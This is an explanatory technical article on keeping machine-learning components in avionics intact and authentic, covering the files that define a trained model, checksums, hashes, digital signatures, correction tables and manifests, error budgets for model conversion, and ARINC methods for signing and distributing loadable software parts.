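# Integrity verification and secure update of machine-learning components in safety-critical avionics

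## What is a learned component in an aircraft, and what could go wrong with its files?

Avionics are the electronic systems, such as computers, sensors, displays and radios, that an aircraft's crew uses to navigate, communicate and control the flight. Their behaviour depends largely on software, which engineers on the ground replace many times over an aircraft's life. Integrity verification means establishing that the software and data in a computer are exactly those that the responsible engineers approved. Secure update means replacing them without letting anyone else insert their own files. Both practices are older than machine learning in aviation, but a learned component is a new kind of content for them to handle. It is a large table of numbers that a computer derived from examples, and no engineer can read it line by line to see what it does.

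### Boxes, shared computers and software with part numbers

Much of an aircraft's avionics comes in line-replaceable units, boxes that a mechanic can replace at the aircraft. Traditionally each box did one job, but in newer designs several functions share a computer, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. The shared computer gives each function a partition, a reserved portion of memory and processor time, so that a fault in one function does not affect the others. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe such a platform that serves both emergency lighting and ordinary cabin lighting.

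A loadable software part is software or data with its own part number, separate from the hardware's, which a mechanic can install without changing the hardware. The supplier, usually the firm that builds the equipment, writes the software and assigns its part number. The aircraft manufacturer checks that the part works with the rest of the aircraft type and releases it to operators. The airline keeps a library of parts, decides which aircraft should receive the new one and maintains the records. A mechanic, who may work for the airline or for a separate maintenance firm, loads the part. Each aircraft has a baseline, the approved set of hardware, software, model and data versions, and the mechanic's job is to leave the aircraft matching it.

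Loading requires a data loader and a maintenance interface. The data loader is a portable or onboard device that transfers parts into the equipment. The maintenance interface is a connection and operating mode reserved for servicing and kept separate from the equipment's normal flight functions. Wireless links now carry some of this traffic. AIN's *Universal Avionics Connected FMS Receives EASA Certification* (November 2026) covered an upgrade that lets a conventional flight management system synchronise data wirelessly. The flight management system is the computer that holds the route.

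### What a trained model is

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. In machine learning (ML), they write a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets the numbers. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data rather than instructions determine how a learned component behaves. In supervised learning, the type of ML that matters most in aviation, developers collect inputs and the right answer for each. The training procedure repeatedly runs the formula on the inputs, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. The final numbers are called the weights, and the formula and weights together are the trained model.

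A helicopter function shows what this looks like in practice. Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, built a neural network (a model made of layers of simple weighted sums) that works out the weight from the way the helicopter behaves at takeoff. It takes 14 flight parameters, among them speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. That makes 350 numbers in and one number out:

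weight: ℝ^(25×14) → ℝ

Other code rescales each input to a common range before the network runs, then converts the network's output back into kilograms. Together, the model and this data processing make up what engineers call the ML constituent. The deployed model is the version that runs on the aircraft computer after conversion and installation.

The developers set statistical targets because they could not write down the correct output for each input, as they would for ordinary software. The average error on test data not used in training must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. They also defined an operational design domain, the range of input conditions for which they designed and tested the model, and added a check that marks the output invalid when the inputs fall outside it.

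A damaged program often crashes, but a damaged model may keep running and give wrong results. The network's last step limits its output to a permitted range, so even if the network's weights were damaged, the estimator would still produce a believable figure between the helicopter's empty and maximum weights. The validity check would probably miss the damage because it examines the network's inputs, not its weights. The estimate is intended partly for terrain-warning systems, which could overestimate how well the helicopter can climb if they received too low a figure.

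### Trained on the ground, then frozen

Current guidance assumes that learning stops before the model reaches the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose models stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in operation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that the FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems. The FAA is concerned that a learning system may become less safe after approval as it adapts, so regulators might need continuous monitoring or repeated certification, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

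EASA, the European aviation safety agency, focused on supervised learning in its 2024 concept paper and set only initial objectives for unsupervised learning, where the training data don't include the right answers. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue for comment. It would add reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

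*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace describing to an industry panel the result of freezing a model: "Same input, same output every time." Freezing also makes file protection much simpler, because a frozen model has one correct set of weights that an inspector can compare with the weights on board. If the weights changed legitimately during every flight, there would be no fixed reference for that comparison.

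### Which learned functions exist so far

Very few aircraft contain learned components. At the end of 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems. Two years later, there are many prototypes and flight tests, but regulators have formally accepted little.

Collins Aerospace has progressed furthest in the American approval process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a much heavier calculation. The FAA approved an issue paper for it, a document that settles how an applicant will show compliance with the rules. This approval covers the method of compliance, not a particular product on a particular aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose the function because little could go wrong, since the pilot can ignore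 the advice. They expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. When EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, it said industry was exploring AI assistance to aircrew and listed no approved product.

Several developers have flown or demonstrated learned functions without such acceptance. Dassault Aviation tested two AI cockpit algorithms in flight on its Rafale fighter with a view to a version of the aircraft planned for the 2030s, according to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026). Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, uses ML in its autonomy system for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. At the panel Evans reported on, the company described a taxiing demonstration in which the aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object. At the same event, the head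 of uAvionix said Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera system that detects other traffic.

The helicopter weight estimator has run on two existing types of avionics computer, but its developers do not report any approval. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) covers an earlier version of the estimator and a second research model, which calculates the loads on a helicopter's structure.

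Regulators have studied other functions jointly with industry. EASA examined visual landing guidance with the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing, and also considered a pilot aid that suggests radio frequencies. Another joint report, EASA's *CoDANN II*, analyses the visual detection of other aircraft. Daedalean and the FAA also researched runway guidance for automatic landing together, which led to an FAA report in 2022. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference included FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew compare options when making a decision.

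The more ambitious proposals would use machine learning for flight control and collision avoidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds great potential in both uses, but no settled way to certify such systems.

### How bad a failure would be

Aviation engineers grade a function by the harm its failure could cause. They list the ways it can fail and how each would affect the aircraft and the people in it, then sort these failure conditions into five classes. Each class has a matching design assurance level, from A to E, which sets how rigorously the developer must specify, build and test the item. More severe failures must be rarer, and the customary limit for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is about one in a billion flight hours.

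Luettig and colleagues applied the classes to an experimental system that uses neural networks to identify devices plugged into a shared avionics computer. The system applies a range of currents, records the voltages and infers from the curve whether the device is, for example, a red or a blue lamp. Its possible failures span the full range of classes, even though the task seems harmless.

| Level | Failure condition | General meaning | Example in the lighting system |
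|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | The system drives some other device as if it were a lamp, with a risk of fire |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | The emergency lighting finds no lamps and stays dark |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | A broken lamp passes as healthy and gives no light |
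| D | Minor | A slight effect | A healthy lamp counts as broken, and a mechanic replaces it early |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | A lamp lights up in the wrong colour |

The worst failure an item can contribute to normally determines its level, so the emergency lighting belongs at level A and the cabin lighting at D, although both use the same recognition method on the same platform. Collins's altitude adviser is at D, and the developers of the weight estimator assumed C. *DEM* (2024) noted that no neural network had reached level A, and EASA does not yet accept ML items at A or B.

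An assurance level describes how an item was developed. The reviews, tests and analyses that support it apply to one exact version. If another file replaces that version in the aircraft, this evidence does not cover the new file, however high the assurance level.

### Accident and attack

A model file can go wrong by accident or through a deliberate attack. Accidents include a failed memory cell, a transfer that breaks off halfway, and a mechanic picking the wrong item from a list. The traditional safety process deals mainly with accidents; Luettig and colleagues observe that it "assumes human-designed systems with good intentions". Attacks need different defences. Random damage occurs independently of the checks, so engineers can calculate how often it will get past them, but an attacker studies the checks and prepares a file that will pass.

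Protection of a file breaks down into three properties, and the weight estimator can illustrate each of them.

- *Integrity* means that the data are complete and unaltered. Suppose that a fault in a storage card flips one bit, and one of the weights changes from 0.5 to 1.0. The file has lost its integrity, and it would have lost it just the same had a person made the change.
- *Authenticity* means that the data come from the party named as their source. Suppose that a stranger trains a different weight estimator and labels it with the supplier's name and part number. Nothing has damaged the file, but it is a forgery.
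- *Freshness* means that the data are the version now in force. Suppose that the supplier withdraws version 3 because it underestimates weight at high altitude, and issues version 4. A copy of version 3 is still genuine and undamaged, and it is the wrong thing to install. Reinstalling it on purpose, to bring the known weakness back, is a rollback attack. A mechanic with an old disk can produce the same result innocently.

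### Checksums, hashes, signatures and certificates

The oldest tool is the checksum, a short value that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver calculates again. If the checksum were a simple sum, three weights of 3, 5 and 9 would give 17. Damage that turned the 5 into a 6 would change the sum to 18, and the receiver would notice. Real checksums use better arithmetic, and a good 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion. A checksum offers almost no protection against deliberate changes, however. Someone who raises the 5 to 6 can lower the 9 to 8 to keep the sum at 17, or can calculate a new checksum for the altered file, since the calculation involves no secret.

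A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of data, and nobody knows a feasible way to find different data with the same fingerprint. Changing one bit of one weight produces a fingerprint that looks unrelated to the old one. A hash therefore prevents the trick with the 6 and the 8. It does not stop an attacker who replaces both the file and its fingerprint, so the protection depends on how securely the genuine fingerprint was delivered.

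Digital signatures address that weakness. The supplier holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The supplier uses the private key to produce a signature over the file's fingerprint. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. One check therefore covers both integrity and authenticity. It does not establish freshness, because the signature on the withdrawn version 3 remains valid. The equipment also needs a trustworthy record of which version is current.

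A receiver still has to know whose public key it has. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an authority the receiver already trusts, that a particular key belongs to a particular organisation. (This is unrelated to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate.) Another authority may vouch for the first one, but the chain has to end at a root of trust, which is the hardware and the first code or key that all later checks rely on and that nothing else checks. This might be a public key that the manufacturer fixes permanently into a chip at the factory. An attacker who could replace that key could make forged files pass every check that depends on it.

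### From training to flight

These tools protect a file only from the moment someone applies them, and a model has a long history before anyone signs it. It can change, or another can take its place, at each of these stages:

1. **Data collection.** Engineers gather and label the examples. Altered examples produce an altered model, an attack that specialists call data poisoning.
2. **Training.** The procedure writes the weights to a file on a development computer. Anyone with access to that computer could edit or exchange the file, or plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.
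3. **Conversion.** Engineers export the model to a neutral format and turn it into code and data for the aircraft computer. In the helicopter projects the exported model always needed some adjustment before the code generator would accept it, so at this stage the file changes for legitimate reasons, and an illegitimate change has some cover.
4. **Packaging and signing.** The supplier builds the loadable software part, numbers it and signs it. A file that someone swapped just before this step receives a genuine signature.
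5. **Distribution and storage.** The part passes through the servers of the supplier, the aircraft manufacturer, the airline and perhaps a maintenance firm.
6. **Loading.** A mechanic transfers the part through the data loader and the maintenance interface, and may install the wrong part or an outdated one.
7. **Operation.** The equipment keeps the model in storage and copies it into working memory to run it, where a fault or an intruder could still alter it after every earlier check has passed.

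## What exactly must be kept intact when the software part is a trained model?

The weights are the obvious thing to protect, because they determine most of a neural network's behaviour. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a test in which one randomly chosen input was enough to run all of it. A conventional program would need many inputs, because much of its behaviour depends on which branches it takes.

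However, the weights alone do not determine the output. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting an aviation standard for developing ML systems. Its presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats the ML constituent, including its data processing, as "a single entity for assurance purposes". The draft leaves information security out of scope, so it does not specify how to keep that entity intact once it is a set of files.

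### What determines the output

The helicopter weight estimator that Valot and colleagues built at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA shows how many things must be kept intact when the software part is a trained model.

| Element | In the weight estimator | What a change to it alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A network for sequences, then a weighted sum, then a limiter | The same weights enter different formulas |
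| Weights | Arrays of numbers for the first two of these | The estimate changes, perhaps only for some takeoffs |
| Numerical format | 32-bit floating point or 16-bit integers | Rounding errors grow, or a value exceeds the largest storable number |
| Input definition | 14 parameters in a fixed order, sampled twice a second | The network receives altitude where it should receive speed |
| Scaling | A lower and an upper bound for each input and for the output | Every value shifts |
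| Domain limits | Rules that mark the output invalid | Unreliable estimates pass as valid |
| Monitor thresholds | Settings of a separate model that looks for unusual data | Warnings come too often or not at all |
| Inference code | C code that carries out the network's arithmetic | The calculation itself changes |
| Compiler and options | Two different compilers for one of the processors | Results differ in the last digits |
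| Processor | One of two avionics processors | Rounding or the order of stored bytes differs |

Scaling looks like housekeeping, but it can alter the function as much as the weights can. The estimator converts each input x to a number between 0 and 1:

x′ = (x − lower) / (upper − lower)

With the range [−100, 50], an input of 0 becomes 100/150, or 0.667. If someone changes the upper bound to 100, by mistake or on purpose, the same input becomes 100/200, or 0.5. During training, 0.5 stood for a reading of −25, so the network responds as if the reading were −25. No weight has changed, so a hash of the weights file still matches. A check on the input's range would also pass, because 0 is a legitimate reading in both ranges.

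The same thing can happen at the output. Suppose that a helicopter weighs 2,000 kg empty and may take off at up to 4,000 kg, and that the software maps network outputs from 0 to 1 onto that range. It converts an output of 0.5 to 3,000 kg. If it used the 5,000 kg limit of a heavier variant, it would convert the same output to 3,500 kg.

The domain limits are also specific to a particular set of weights. The developers may set them narrower than the sensors' ranges because they have too little data from some conditions or because the model performs poorly there. A retrained model may perform poorly under other conditions that the old limits would not exclude.

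### Inside the weight estimator

The estimator's network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network for data that arrive in sequence. It works through the 25 moments of a takeoff one at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, a memory c and an output h. At each moment t it calculates:

f = clamp(W_f·x_t + R_f·h_(t−1) + B_f)

c_t = f ⊙ c_(t−1) + i ⊙ c̃

h_t = o ⊙ clamp(c_t)

x_t stands for the 14 scaled inputs, and W, R and B are weights. The clamp function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The quantities i, o and c̃ are computed with the same kind of formula as f, each with its own weights. The network keeps a share f of the old memory, adds a share i of the new content c̃, and outputs a share o of the memory. It runs through the sequence forwards and backwards, and a weighted sum of the results gives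 the estimate. Both lists start at zero for each takeoff, so nothing left over from an earlier flight can affect the estimate.

A standard LSTM uses a smooth curve, the sigmoid, where this one uses the clamp. The developers replaced the sigmoid because it requires slow exponential calculations. They also replaced another function that had no upper limit and could have let intermediate values grow too large to store. For a sum of 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.62 and the clamp gives 0.5, so weights trained for one version are slightly wrong for the other. The developers allow for further training if the accuracy suffers. Both versions can have arrays of the same dimensions, so a file made for one would load into the other without an error.

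Besides limiting average error to 3%, the developers required R², the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates account for, to exceed 80%. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of maximum takeoff weight and R² was 84.9%. They then resampled the test results 10,000 times to estimate how much chance could have improved these figures. At 99% confidence, the average error stayed below 2%, against an allowance of 3.15%, and R² stayed above 82.8%, against a minimum of 76%. This calculation accounts for random variation in the choice of samples, but not for future takeoffs that differ in kind from them.

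The team measured this accuracy on the trained model in the training environment. To claim the same accuracy for the deployed model, they required its output to match the trained model's bit for bit on every test input. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, settings and number format on two computers, a 900 MHz NXP T1042 and a 300 MHz Texas Instruments TMS570, and the outputs matched for eight of them.

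The ninth used the T1042 with one compiler's ordinary settings and 32-bit numbers. This compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single "fused" instructions, which round once instead of twice. For example, if results are kept to two significant digits, separate instructions multiply 1.1 by 1.1, round the result from 1.21 to 1.2, then subtract 1.2 to get 0. A fused instruction subtracts 1.2 from the unrounded 1.21 and gets 0.01. When the team switched on the compiler's strict option, which forbids the merging, the outputs matched again. Whether the accuracy evidence carried over therefore depended on one compiler setting, even though the source code, weights and processor were the same.

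### Weights as a parameter data item

Valot and colleagues kept the weights separate from the code as a parameter data item, which is data that changes how software behaves without changing its executable code. Configuration tables and databases are typical examples. The category comes from DO-178C (2011), the main standard for airborne software, and was new in that version, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). They chose it because weights are likely to change more often than the algorithm. They can retrain the model and issue new weights without changing the code or its evidence.

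That arrangement works only if the code can safely run any weights it might receive. An interface document fixes the dimensions of each array and limits how large its contents can be. The team required the overall magnitude of each weight array to stay below what it was before training, because training usually moves weights around their starting values without making them larger. A mathematical analysis then confirmed that no intermediate result could exceed the range of its storage format.

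These limits prevent overflow but cannot identify the approved model. The code is designed to accept any set of weights with the right dimensions and a permitted magnitude, even if the values are wrong.

Specialists disagree about whether weights belong in this category. *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2022) explains what the standard requires of such a file. The file must have the defined structure and contain nothing extra. Each element must have the correct value and be consistent with the others. At levels A to C, the developer must also show that verification covered every element.

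An engineer can check a runway length in a database against a survey, but has no outside source for the correct value of a weight. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that parameter data items would not suit ML models, because the standard requires verification of all behaviour that results from the file's contents. They judged this practical for small tables but impossible for large networks. They proposed treating the trained model as a detailed software requirement from which engineers write code. The standard sets no objectives for such requirements at level D, the level they studied.

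Valot and colleagues assumed level C, where the rule on covering every element applies. Their tests check that the weights on the target computer match those that training produced, that their magnitudes are within bounds, and that the complete model meets its statistical targets. The first two checks cover every weight but do not show what each weight contributes to the output. The approach therefore depends on a certification authority agreeing that a weight is correct if it is identical to its trained value, and accepting statistical tests in place of an element-by-element account of behaviour.

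The team extracts the weights from the exported model with a script and converts them to binary for the aircraft computer. Byte order can cause errors at this step because some processors store the four bytes of a 32-bit number in the opposite order from most training computers. The weight 0.5 consists of the bytes 3F 00 00 00 in one order and 00 00 00 3F in the other. A processor that reads them in the wrong order gets a number so small that it is effectively zero.

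The team calculates a reference checksum before the binary conversion, and the aircraft computer verifies it at power-on, before the model runs. Because the reference predates the conversion, the comparison can reveal a faulty conversion as well as later damage. A checksum taken after the conversion would match the file even if the conversion had scrambled it. Both calculations must cover the numbers in the same agreed form. Like any checksum, this one does not protect against deliberate forgery.

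### One function, several files

A cryptographic hash covers the bytes of a file, and conversion changes those bytes even when the model still computes the same function. For example, a training program might save a model's two weights, 0.5 and 0.25, as text, while one converter might write them as eight bytes and another might write the same eight bytes in a different order. All three files contain the same numbers but have different hashes. In practice, conversion also removes material the aircraft does not need, such as training settings, and adds whatever the target computer requires.

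An inspector who compares the hash of the training team's file with the hash of the file on the aircraft will therefore find a mismatch even when nothing is wrong. Each hash still identifies its own file, but showing that the two files correspond requires evidence about what they compute.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot and his colleagues, introduces an ML model description between the trained model and the deployed one. This description records the architecture and final weights unambiguously and omits everything that concerns only training, so engineers can build the aircraft version from a complete specification.

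For the description, the group used ONNX, a widely used exchange format for neural networks. ONNX does not define certain operations precisely or specify what happens when a result is too large for its number type. Jenn's *SONNX* describes a working group that is preparing a safety-related version of the format to fill such gaps. Valot and colleagues object that few people in machine learning use the project's description format and that its rigid definitions rule out optimisations for particular hardware. They pass the model on in standard ONNX and write the exact algorithm in Scade, a design tool whose code generator meets aviation's requirements for trusted tools.

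How exact a description needs to be depends on how closely the two models must agree. The 2025 work distinguishes four levels, each of which adds detail to the one before:

- **SL0** is pure mathematics, with perfectly precise real numbers.
- **SL1** adds the number format and what happens at its limits. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so the description must specify the result of 127 + 1.
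- **SL2** adds the order of every elementary operation and the approximation used for functions such as exponentials. Order matters because computers round. With two significant digits, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 10, since each small addition disappears in rounding, while 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 11.
- **SL3** adds the hardware and the compiler's use of it, including fused instructions and the rounding rule. At this level the two models agree to the last bit.

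### An error budget for conversion

Agreement to the last bit is a demanding condition, and the group also worked out how much disagreement a project could tolerate. Let f be the truth, f̂₁ the trained model and f̂₂ the deployed model. M is a measure of error, such as the average error, and R_M is the limit that the designer has set for it. The developers hold back part of that limit as a reserve, g_M, and calculate from it the largest difference ε_M that they can allow between the two models on any one input. The rule is:

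if |M(f, f̂₁)| ≤ R_M − g_M and max |f̂₁ − f̂₂| ≤ ε_M, then |M(f, f̂₂)| ≤ R_M

On each input, the deployed model's absolute error can exceed the trained model's by at most the difference between their outputs. If that difference is never more than ε, the average absolute error cannot rise by more than ε, so the reserve must equal ε. In the 2025 version of the weight estimator, the trained model's average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, on the model's own output scale, which left 0.017 for conversion. Other measures allowed less, and R² was the strictest, with a tolerance of 0.008.

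The group then ran the model in several number formats and recorded the largest difference from the trained model.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (a 32-bit number cut to 16 bits) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
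| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version also ran on the T1042, with the same largest difference as on an ordinary server.

The tolerance for R² is too loose for a worst-case guarantee. The published formula multiplies ε by the model's average signed error, 0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. But conversion errors could push every estimate further from the true value, and then nothing would cancel. Using the average absolute error, 0.053, lowers the tolerance to roughly 0.003. The 32-bit version and the 16-bit integer version still pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version is borderline.

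A practical advantage of the budget is that the second test needs no true weights. The implementation team only has to compare two sets of predictions, without knowing which accuracy measures the designers chose. However, the comparison covers a finite set of inputs, and the difference could be larger on untested inputs between them. The group suggests that future work might prove a bound or estimate the probability of exceeding it.

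The evidence must also cover the tools. The 2025 work gives three grounds for believing that a converted model is equivalent to the original: a qualified conversion tool, a tool with enough experience in service, or a review that compares the two models. For the 2026 estimator, the team used a qualified code generator, inspected the Scade design against the ONNX description, compared checksums of the weights, and compared the outputs bit by bit. A record that links the two files would therefore contain the hash of each, the tools with their versions and settings, any adjustments made by hand, the comparison inputs, and both the largest difference found and the largest allowed.

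### A network and the list of its mistakes

Some designs tie their parts together even more tightly. ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance system, advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its logic is an enormous table that lists the best advice for each situation. Even a much reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

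In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined networks with small correction tables for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They ran each network on every point of a grid of possible situations and compared its advice with the original table. Wherever the network was wrong, they stored the situation and the right advice in its correction table. In operation, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

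The version that advises turns has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous pieces of advice. The version that advises climbs and descents has nine. On average, the networks alone gave the right advice at 99.65% of grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. Combined with its table, each network gives the right advice at every grid point. Between grid points, the software uses the nearest one, so the guarantee does not cover every position an aircraft can be in. The networks and tables together occupy 4.76 MiB for turns and 222.83 MiB for climbs and descents. The full ACAS X handles a much larger range of situations and would need larger files.

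A table of this kind is valid for only one network. Suppose network A is wrong in situations 12 and 47, and its table corrects both, so the pair never gives wrong advice. Engineers retrain A and obtain network B, which is better because it is wrong only in situation 80. If a mechanic installs B but leaves A's table in place, the aircraft gives wrong advice in situation 80, even though both files are genuine and undamaged and each has passed its tests as part of another pair.

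Networks within a single release can also be swapped. All 40 turn networks have three hidden layers of 100 nodes, so any of them would load in another's place, and neither the size nor the structure of the file would reveal the error.

Christensen and colleagues organize the parts with a manifest, a file that lists the others and the conditions for using them. It gives a version, the function, the number format and, for each input, the unit, range and grid spacing. It also names each network file and table file, with the situations where it applies. The grid spacing is part of the function because it determines which stored point represents the aircraft's actual position. Their published structure identifies files by name and has no field for a hash, so a different file with the same name would also match.

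### A manifest that binds the set

Adding hashes turns such a list into a test of whether the parts belong together. For the weight estimator, a manifest could have these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Part number and version of the manifest, and the function |
| Applicability | Helicopter variants and part numbers of the permitted computers |
| Model description | Hash of the approved ONNX file, list of layers and their dimensions |
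| Weights | Part number, hash, order of the arrays, number format and byte order |
| Inputs | Order, units, sampling rate, 25 time steps, and both scaling bounds for each parameter |
| Output | Unit and the two weights that define its scale |
| Domain limits | The validity rules, or the hash of the file that contains them |
| Monitor | Hash of the monitoring model and its thresholds |
| Inference code | Part number and hash of the executable |
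| Build record | Exporter, code generator and compiler, with versions and options |
| Replication evidence | Reference to the comparison report, with the tolerance and the largest difference |

A Safety Net would need one more field, which pairs the hash of each network with the hash of its correction table.

The aircraft computer can use some of these fields directly. It can calculate the hash of every installed file, read its own hardware part number and refuse to run the model unless everything matches one manifest. It should not accept a weights file merely because some approved manifest lists it, since that would let a mechanic combine B with A's table. Other fields, such as the compiler options, are for engineers on the ground. The computer cannot determine which options produced its code, but the hash of the executable covers their effect, and the build record lets the supplier reproduce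 it years later.

A supplier could avoid mismatches by packing everything into one part with one number, but it would then have to reissue the whole part for each new set of weights. It would also lose some of the convenience for which Valot and colleagues separated weights from code. With separate parts and a manifest, the supplier can reissue only the weights and the manifest if the scaling, limits and monitor still suit the new model. The manifest is then the most sensitive file in the set and needs its own digital signature, because anyone who can rewrite its hashes can make a different set of parts look approved.

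## How is a software part signed and carried from the supplier to the aircraft?

Suppose the supplier of the helicopter weight estimator retrains the model and releases new weights with a matching manifest. The files will pass through several companies' computers before a mechanic loads them, and the recipient must be able to tell that they are still the supplier's files. For decades, suppliers sent software on floppy disks and later CDs, and airlines protected it by limiting who could handle the disks. The equipment could detect accidental damage or a file chosen by mistake, but Gould, Touzeau and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Software Distribution and Dataload Cyber Recommendations Report*, found few protections against files crafted to pass those checks.

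### The threats that electronic delivery brought

Researchers at Boeing, the University of Washington and Siemens analysed the move from disks to networks in 2007, while Boeing was building an electronic distribution system for its 787. In *Secure Network-Enabled Commercial Airplane Operations*, Robinson, Sampigethaya and colleagues modelled a chain in which a supplier sends a part to an aircraft manufacturer, an airline or a maintenance firm, which stores it and passes it on. The attacker in their model may break in through a network or work for one of these companies.

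The main threat to safety in this model is a well-informed attacker who substitutes a fake for a critical part, or alters the part so coherently that nothing on board detects the change. Robinson, Sampigethaya and colleagues, in *Challenges for IT Infrastructure Supporting Secure Network-Enabled Commercial Airplane Operations*, added attacks that leave the file untouched, such as delaying a part, blocking it, replaying an old one or diverting it to the wrong aircraft. If the supplier withdraws version 3 of the weights and an attacker delays version 4, the helicopter keeps flying with version 3, even though every file is genuine. An attacker could also harm the airline's business by making the cabin lights misbehave to alarm passengers, or by raising false alarms that delay flights.

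The group's requirements go beyond integrity and authenticity. The receiver must check that the sender has the right to send this kind of part. Every action must leave a record of who took it. The next trusted company in the chain must detect tampering, so that a bad part does not travel further. The protection must also cover the part's identity, or someone could relabel a genuine part, such as the weights for a different helicopter variant.

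The group's solution to these requirements was for the source to sign the part itself and add a timestamp. An encrypted link between two companies, known as a virtual private network, does not meet the requirements because it protects data only between its two ends. If someone alters the weights on the manufacturer's server, the link still delivers the altered file.

### From files to a numbered part

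The supplier first packages the files as loadable software parts. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers write ARINC technical standards together. One of these, *Loadable Software Standards* (2019), known as ARINC 665, sets the numbering, content, labelling and format of parts and of media sets, which are collections of parts for delivery. A part consists of data files and a header file. The header gives the part number, identifies the equipment that the part fits and lists the data files with their checksums. The supplier could package the estimator's weights and manifest as two data files in one part or as separate parts.

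The supplier then calculates a cryptographic hash of the part and signs it with a private key. In *Impact of Public Key Enabled Applications on the Operation and Maintenance*, Robinson, Li and colleagues (2007) gave this task to quality managers with the authority to release software. They also suggested that airlines specify who may sign which kinds of part, particularly for level A parts. The scheme assumes that nobody has stolen the private key.

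### Three ways to attach a signature

Gould and colleagues recount that no common standard existed when Airbus developed the A380 and Boeing the 787, so each company devised its own way of signing parts. ARINC 835, *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2014), documents both methods. According to its contents list, Airbus uses a "secured header file", while Boeing uses a signature file with metadata describing the part.

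The third option is a crate, a digital container for sending software parts and other content between aerospace companies. ARINC 827, *Electronic Distribution of Software by Crate (EDS Crate)* (2025), defines its format. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, treats all three methods as acceptable in its *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022).

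| Method | Location of the signature | What it covers | After the airline unpacks the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | A secured header file | The software part | The part still has its signature |
| Boeing | A signature file with metadata | The software part | The part still has its signature if the airline keeps the two files together |
| Signed crate | The crate's security file, crate.xml | The full contents of the crate, including any documents | The part has no signature of its own |

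A crate protects its contents all the way to the aircraft only if the airline keeps it whole. For example, a crate might hold the weights, the manifest and a release note. The airline's server checks the signature, moves the weights and manifest into the parts library and deletes the rest. If someone later alters the weights, the data loader has no signature to check them against. Deleting only the release note would also make the signature check fail, because the signature covers the full contents. The Aerospace Industries Association points out that ARINC 827 was meant for transfers from one point to another. To extend its protection to the aircraft, an airline must keep all the contents and crate.xml until the final check before loading.

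A crate also cannot replace a machine-learning part's manifest. The crate ties the weights to the right scaling file during transport, but once the loader has unpacked it, the aircraft computer receives separate parts and needs the manifest to match them.

Boeing's method helps during the changeover because Boeing or an airline can sign parts from suppliers that do not yet sign their own. The signature protects a part only from the time of signing, so if someone altered the weights on the way from the supplier to the airline, the airline would sign the altered version.

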